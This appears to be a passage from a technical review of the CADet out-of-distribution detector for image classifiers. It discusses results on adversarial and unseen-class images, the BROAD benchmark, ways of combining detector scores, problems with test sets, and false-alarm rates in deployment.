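Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. They say that features learned without labels mostly describe what the images have in common, and less what separates one class from another. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without labels and used a Mahalanobis detector on both. With house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC was 90.8 for the label-free network and 89.1 for the supervised one. With images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are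 closer to CIFAR-10's, it was only 78.4 for the label-free network, compared with 87.5 for the supervised one.

This fits the plant result but not ImageNet-O, where the unseen classes are also close to ImageNet's and contrastive features improve CADet by more than eleven points. The way ImageNet-O was built may explain the difference. Selecting its images again with another kind of network, or without one, would show how much of CADet's advantage there comes from contrastive learning.

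### Results on adversarial images

The authors made all three attacks against a separate supervised ResNet-50, using ImageNet validation images. Feature squeezing, one of the detectors in the comparison, checks whether a classifier's answer changes when the image is simplified. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) examines how an image's features lie among their neighbours. For each earlier detector, the table gives the backbone with the better average:

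| Detector and backbone | Tuned on attacks | PGD | CW | FGSM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, contrastive | Yes | 94.71 | 88.00 | 95.98 | 92.90 |
| LID, supervised | Yes | 93.13 | 91.08 | 93.55 | 92.59 |
| Hu and colleagues, contrastive | Yes | 94.80 | 95.19 | 78.18 | 89.39 |
| Hu and colleagues, contrastive | No | 75.69 | 75.74 | 69.20 | 73.54 |
| CADet, supervised | No | 75.25 | 71.02 | 83.45 | 76.57 |
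| CADet, contrastive | No | 94.88 | 95.93 | 97.56 | 96.12 |

CADet gets its best result on adversarial images. Without having seen an attack, it beats every detector tuned on attacks, and it is more than 22 points ahead of the only other untuned one. The paper describes the margin as wide, but CADet's margin over the best tuned detector on each attack is small, at 0.08 points for PGD, 0.74 for CW and 1.58 for FGSM. CADet is further ahead on average because each tuned detector does worse on at least one attack. This consistency is more useful than a narrow win on one attack for a system that may face any of them.

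The choice of backbone accounts for nearly 20 points of CADet's average. The authors say this is because an attack makes it harder for the contrastive network to match copies, the task it was trained for. Another possible reason is that the attacks push a supervised network towards a wrong class, and if all the copies move towards the same wrong class, they remain alike. The attacks don't target the contrastive network, so nothing steers its copies in a common direction. Attacking the contrastive network directly would help to separate these explanations, and an attacker who knows about the detector could do so.

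### Cost, backgrounds and larger networks

Scoring an image takes 50 passes through the backbone, one for each copy, in addition to the classifier's own pass. The paper reports that fewer copies may work nearly as well. Calibration uses 2,300 images, or 115,000 copies, but took less than ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. It is needed only once for each kind of normal data.

The authors suggest altering backgrounds during training so that the network learns to ignore them. The detector would then no longer notice unusual backgrounds, which the authors consider acceptable for most uses, but a driving system, for example, might need to recognise an unfamiliar road surface.

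The authors call the performance of a ResNet-50 "insufficient for real-world usage". Other detectors on this kind of network have the same problem. ViM has an AUROC of 89.26 on the plants, higher than contrastive CADet's, but its FPR@95 is 64.59, so it accepts almost two thirds of the plants as normal. It also accepts about three quarters of the ImageNet-O images.

Whether CADet would improve with a larger network remains open. The authors point out that ViM does much better with larger and newer networks, reaching 99.41 on the plants and 92.55 on ImageNet-O with a vision transformer. But that transformer had been trained on ImageNet-21K, another version of the larger collection from which ImageNet-O comes, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that training on this larger collection makes the ImageNet-O test trivial. With a variant of ResNet-101 trained only on the 1,000 standard classes, ViM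 scored 89.30 and 83.87, little better than with the smaller ResNet-50d.

More recent networks still struggle when unseen classes are close to the known ones. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of its classes. They tested eight image classifiers, each with 21 detectors. A ResNet-50 did worst, accepting 80.2% of these images as normal at the FPR@95 threshold even with its best detector. The best classifier still accepted 64.4%. It combined DINOv3-7B, a very large backbone trained without labels, with a classification layer trained with labels.

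## Later tests and use in deployment

The CADet paper tested the detector on two kinds of anomaly. Four of its five authors, joined by Pierre-André Noël, then built BROAD (Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity), a benchmark that covers five kinds. They described it in *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023), and the published version appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. They argued that most research looked only at unseen classes, so a detector could do well by recognising the one kind of anomaly its designers had expected.

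### Five kinds of shift

BROAD uses ImageNet as the normal data and has twelve datasets of anomalies:

- Unseen classes come from the iNaturalist plants, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, a set of 17,632 photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.
- Adversarial images come from PGD and a second attack, AutoAttack. The authors aimed each at a ResNet-50 and, separately, at a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network. Pixels can move by up to 0.05, compared with 0.02 for PGD in the CADet paper.
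- Synthetic images come from two image generators, with 25 pictures per ImageNet class from each.
- Corrupted images have blur, noise, snow or changed brightness, always at the highest of five strengths.
- The last dataset has 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes prominently.

Pictures with several labels had received little attention before. Suppose a system that looks for dangerous objects receives a photograph of a knife and a hat. If the classifier labels it "hat", which is correct, the system misses the knife. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because it can still give only one label. The study also included 2,000 photographs from the same source that show only one ImageNet class each. Nearly every detector did little better than guessing on these, so detectors respond mostly to the second object rather than to the change of source.

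Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 existing scores on both networks, and none was reliable on all five kinds. The table gives the AUROC for some of these scores. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the class the network predicts. Each ensemble combines eight scores.

| Detector | Unseen classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
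| *Vision Transformer* | | | | | | |
| CADet, reduced | 20.91 | 67.12 | 59.82 | 79.67 | 54.24 | 56.35 |
| ViM | 95.76 | 56.85 | 61.01 | 79.79 | 68.45 | 72.37 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.38 | 74.75 | 68.98 | 83.29 | 63.41 | 77.56 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17 | 85.64 | 72.45 | 95.55 | 26.06 | 73.77 |
| Ensemble | 94.97 | 82.67 | 78.45 | 92.76 | 73.27 | 84.42 |
| *ResNet-50* | | | | | | |
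| CADet, reduced | 66.79 | 62.40 | 55.65 | 87.15 | 56.88 | 65.77 |
| ViM | 81.55 | 62.91 | 53.26 | 87.00 | 49.01 | 66.75 |
| SHE | 76.71 | 68.37 | 63.87 | 89.79 | 60.91 | 71.93 |
| Ensemble | 80.42 | 75.21 | 62.38 | 90.56 | 60.79 | 73.87 |

On the Transformer, ViM is excellent at detecting unseen classes but barely better than guessing at detecting attacks. The Mahalanobis distance, averaged over all layers, is the best single score for both attacks and corruptions, but it ranks images with several labels as more normal than ordinary images.

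### What BROAD measured of CADet

This benchmark used a much reduced version of CADet to save computation. It measured only in-similarity (how alike the copies of one image are), with five copies instead of 50, and left out the comparison with stored ImageNet pictures. Both networks had learned from labels.

This version ranks 13th among the 17 scores by average AUROC on the ResNet-50 and 15th on the Transformer. It detects blurred images very well, with AUROCs of 96.17 and 98.12. Its main weakness is detecting unseen classes, where it gets 37.88 on ImageNet-O with the ResNet-50 and only 8.30 on the iNaturalist plants with the Transformer.

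An AUROC below 50 means that the detector tends to rate anomalies as more normal than ordinary images. At 8.30, it rates a random plant picture as more normal than a random ImageNet picture in almost 92% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the result to 91.70, but it would also reduce the Transformer's 98.12 on blurred images to 1.88. Picking the right direction therefore requires knowing which anomaly to expect. The paper doesn't explain the effect. Perhaps different crops of a plant picture all show much the same leaves, while crops of an ordinary scene can gain or lose an object. But the ResNet-50 scores 88.08 on the same plants, so the network must matter too.

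BROAD's version of CADet omits out-similarity, the term in which ImageNet-O images differed most from normal ones in the CADet paper. With both terms, 50 copies and a supervised ResNet-50, CADet had scored 70.73 on ImageNet-O and 95.28 on the plants, so supervised training alone can't explain the lower figures in BROAD. The missing term is the most likely cause, though the smaller number of copies and differences between the two ResNets may contribute.

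In the CADet paper, all attacks targeted a separate network, but BROAD also tests attacks aimed directly at the network the detector uses. The reduced CADet has an AUROC of 64.86 on the ResNet-50 when PGD targets the Transformer, but 45.37 when PGD targets the ResNet-50 itself. This fits the earlier suggestion that a direct attack can keep an image's copies similar. The result doesn't establish how CADet's contrastive backbone would respond to a direct attack, because BROAD doesn't include that backbone.

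Attacks designed to evade a particular detector usually succeed. Guille-Escuret and colleagues accept this, but reply that attacks made for one model often work on others, so people who know nothing about a system can still attack it if it has no detector. A detector forces them to target that system specifically. This benefit is real but limited, and CADet's high scores against attacks apply only to attackers who haven't prepared for it.

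### Combining several scores

Since the scores fail on different anomalies, the authors combined them. Their ensemble computes eight scores for each image, including the reduced CADet, and models how these scores are distributed together on normal images. The model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. If $s$ is the list of eight scores, then

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

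Each of the ten components has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes how the scores vary together. A low density $p(s)$ indicates an anomaly. The authors fitted the mixture to the correctly classified images from a set of 45,000 normal images, without using any OOD images.

The mixture can detect unusual combinations of scores even when each score is normal on its own. For example, two scores might each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, with a correlation of 0.8. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are common for either score, but with a single Gaussian component, the pair (1.5, −1.5) has a density about 22,000 times lower than (1.5, 1.5), because the scores normally rise and fall together.

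The ensemble can also use a score that rates adversarial images as more normal than ordinary ones, since an image that looks too normal is also unusual. When PGD targets the ResNet-50, two of the ensemble's members have AUROCs of only 12.91 and 15.62, yet the ensemble reaches 89.19. Much of that performance may come from another member, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, which reaches 88.19 by itself.

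On the Transformer, the ensemble's average of 84.42 is 6.86 points above the best single score. The gain reported in the text for the ResNet-50 is 4.04 points, which compares the ensemble's 73.87 with the 69.83 of a detector called ReAct. But another detector, SHE, averages 71.93 in the paper's table, so the gain over the best single score is 1.94 points. Most of this gain comes from one of the four sets of attacks, PGD aimed at the ResNet-50, where SHE scores only 56.06. SHE is slightly better than the ensemble on synthetic images and on images with several labels.

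Computing eight scores means the ensemble needs 10 to 14 times as much computation as the classifier alone. A faster version without CADet uses five scores that are quick to compute. It adds only 19% to 25% more computation and still averages 82.65 on the Transformer and 72.27 on the ResNet-50. For most uses, this version looks like the better choice.

Simple scores do even better when the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes. Flagging a brightened photograph that the classifier has labelled correctly may only waste someone's time, so a second comparison tested how well the detectors separated misclassified images from correctly classified normal ones. On the ResNet-50, the highest softmax probability scored an average of 85.43, almost the same as the large ensemble's 85.65, and it requires almost no extra computation.

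Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, combine scores by hypothesis testing. They start with CSI, the earlier contrastive detector, which computes three scores for each of four rotations of an image. They convert each of the 12 scores to a z-value, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images and is negative if the image looks anomalous. With $m_l$ for the smaller of $z_l$ and −0.25, their combined score is

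$$t = \sum_{l=1}^{12} \left(\tfrac{1}{2} m_l - z_l\right) m_l$$

A low total indicates an anomaly. A z-value of −3 contributes −4.5, while one of +3 contributes only about +0.8, so a high score can't cancel an equally extreme low one. Adding the two z-values would give 0. Unlike BROAD's mixture, though, this test counts only low scores as evidence of an anomaly, so it would make little use of a score that tends to be high for anomalies.

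The gains over CSI are mostly small. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average AUROC rises from 95.28 to 95.52. The largest improvement is with house numbers as the normal data, where the average share of anomalies detected at a 5% false alarm rate rises from 75.0% to 84.7%. But when Reehorst and Schniter added further scores to a version that uses class labels, its performance fell from 84.52 to 82.39 in tests that treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as unseen. Their tests used only small images and did not include CADet.

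CADet's false alarm rate matches its target only on average, because the actual rate depends on the calibration images. Reehorst and Schniter choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a limit with a chosen probability, which would also be useful for CADet. By their formula, with CADet's 2,000 calibration images, flagging only images with p-values up to about 0.044 would keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence.

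Fitting a combination of scores to known anomalies can improve detection, but most of the gain can depend on having samples from the same OOD dataset as the test images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared combinations fitted with such samples to combinations fitted only with samples from other OOD datasets. On ImageNet, a score without any fitting had an AUROC of 89.13. A linear combination of 13 measurements reached 92.09 when fitted with samples from the test dataset, but only 90.15 when fitted with other datasets, so about two thirds of the gain disappeared.

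Fitting more parameters made the effect worse. On CIFAR-100, a linear fit to all the network's features scored 94.51 on a familiar OOD dataset but only 74.70 on an unfamiliar one, where the score without fitting reached 80.84. The fit had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Lee and Kang found no such problem when researchers tuned a single constant on a separate validation dataset. The mixture in BROAD and the test by Reehorst and Schniter avoid the problem by fitting only normal images.

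### Normal images in the test sets

Many collections of supposedly OOD images contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of living things. The share was 4.9% for OpenImage-O.

Evaluations of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can penalise the better network when an OOD image also contains an object from a known class. One picture shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A Vision Transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the evaluation counted this as a missed anomaly. A ResNet-50 wrongly guessed squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the evaluation credited it with detecting the image as OOD.

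Because about a fifth of ImageNet-O is mislabelled and actually normal, a detector that ranked every real anomaly above every normal image, and treated the mislabelled images like any other normal ones, would have an AUROC of only about 90. To avoid such errors, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a new test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They also made artificial images that imitate problems such as a broken camera, and found that many detectors that do well on photographs miss these supposedly easy cases.

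### Detection in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues, who built the difficult test set from ImageNet's own validation images, also ran their 21 detectors on the older test sets. CADet is not one of the 21. The table gives the result of the best detector for each entry, on a ResNet-50 and on EVA02-L, a network with about twelve times as many parameters:

| Test set | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: FPR@95 | EVA02-L: AUROC | EVA02-L: FPR@95 |
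|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 93.8 | 31.4 | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 79.5 | 69.2 | 95.8 | 18.0 |
| NINCO | 86.5 | 59.4 | 96.7 | 16.9 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.2 | 80.2 | 84.2 | 65.0 |

Detectors now detect the plant images almost perfectly, and ImageNet-O is much easier than it was in 2023. EVA02-L's 95.8 is above the 90 or so just calculated, so the detector must also rank many of the images that contain ImageNet objects as anomalous, perhaps because those objects are small or in the background. The set drawn from ImageNet remains hard because its images went through the same collection process as the normal ones and often show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed.

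CADet's results still look respectable for a ResNet-50. Its contrastive version scored 82.29 on ImageNet-O and its supervised version scored 95.28 on the plants, both above the best of the 21 detectors in this table. But the networks were trained differently, which affects the comparison. In BROAD, ReAct reached 96.39 on the plants with another ResNet-50. The large improvements since CADet have come more from better networks than from better scoring methods.

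Of the eight classifiers compared, the four with the lowest FPR@95 on the hard set were all pre-trained without labels. They are also the four largest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of size. All four were later trained with ImageNet's labels, either by fine-tuning the network or by training a classification layer.

Models trained on images and text together can also compare a picture with the names of the known classes and a list of other names, and flag it if the other names fit better. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model name 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which lowered the best FPR@95 on the hard set to about 51. Supplying the correct names of the unseen objects instead lowered it to 6.0. The model can evidently tell these objects apart, but nobody can list every object in advance.

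Unlike CADet, this approach needs the names of the known classes. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and Petrusheva, 2025) removes that requirement by finding suitable names in large collections of text. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial anomalies by altering the features of normal images, then trains a small extra network to give anomalies shorter feature vectors. It targets unseen classes that resemble the known ones. Because it relies on vector length, it may share CSI's weakness against attacks.

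Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) come closest to CADet's aim in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They fit a detector to the features of a large pretrained network, using only unlabelled normal data and leaving the network unchanged. One detector measures a feature vector's Mahalanobis distance to the overall average, and the other uses a small diffusion model to test whether the vector is typical of its surroundings. With small or older networks, the better detector depended on the dataset, but the two performed almost equally with the strongest networks. The diffusion-based detector reached an AUROC of 94.3 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, two datasets with similar classes.

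If this pattern holds, CADet's particular score may matter less with a modern backbone, at least for unseen classes. Barkley and colleagues did not test attacks, where CADet had its best results and its choice of score made the most difference. There appear to be no independent tests of the full method. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes CADet in its review of related work, but only as a way to compare two sets of samples.

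### What a deployed detector can promise

A detector like CADet can guarantee a false alarm rate as long as normal inputs continue to come from the same source as the calibration images. Even so, most alerts can be false when anomalies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images are anomalies, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all 10 anomalies, only about 2% of the roughly 510 alerts are real.

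Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. If each alert sends an image to a person for review, checking 510 images instead of 10,000 saves a lot of work, but a vehicle that braked at every alert would be unusable.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten, and up to half of the alerts could be real. But with 2,000 calibration images, this threshold depends on the two lowest scores, so the actual rate could easily be half or twice the intended one. Setting the threshold reliably would take many more calibration images. With a stricter threshold, the detector would also miss more anomalies, and AUROC doesn't show how many because it averages over all thresholds.

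The share of anomalies a detector catches depends on what they are, so no one can guarantee it in advance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detectors on EVA02-L would catch nearly all of ten anomalies if they were iNaturalist plants, but only three or four if they resembled the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k.
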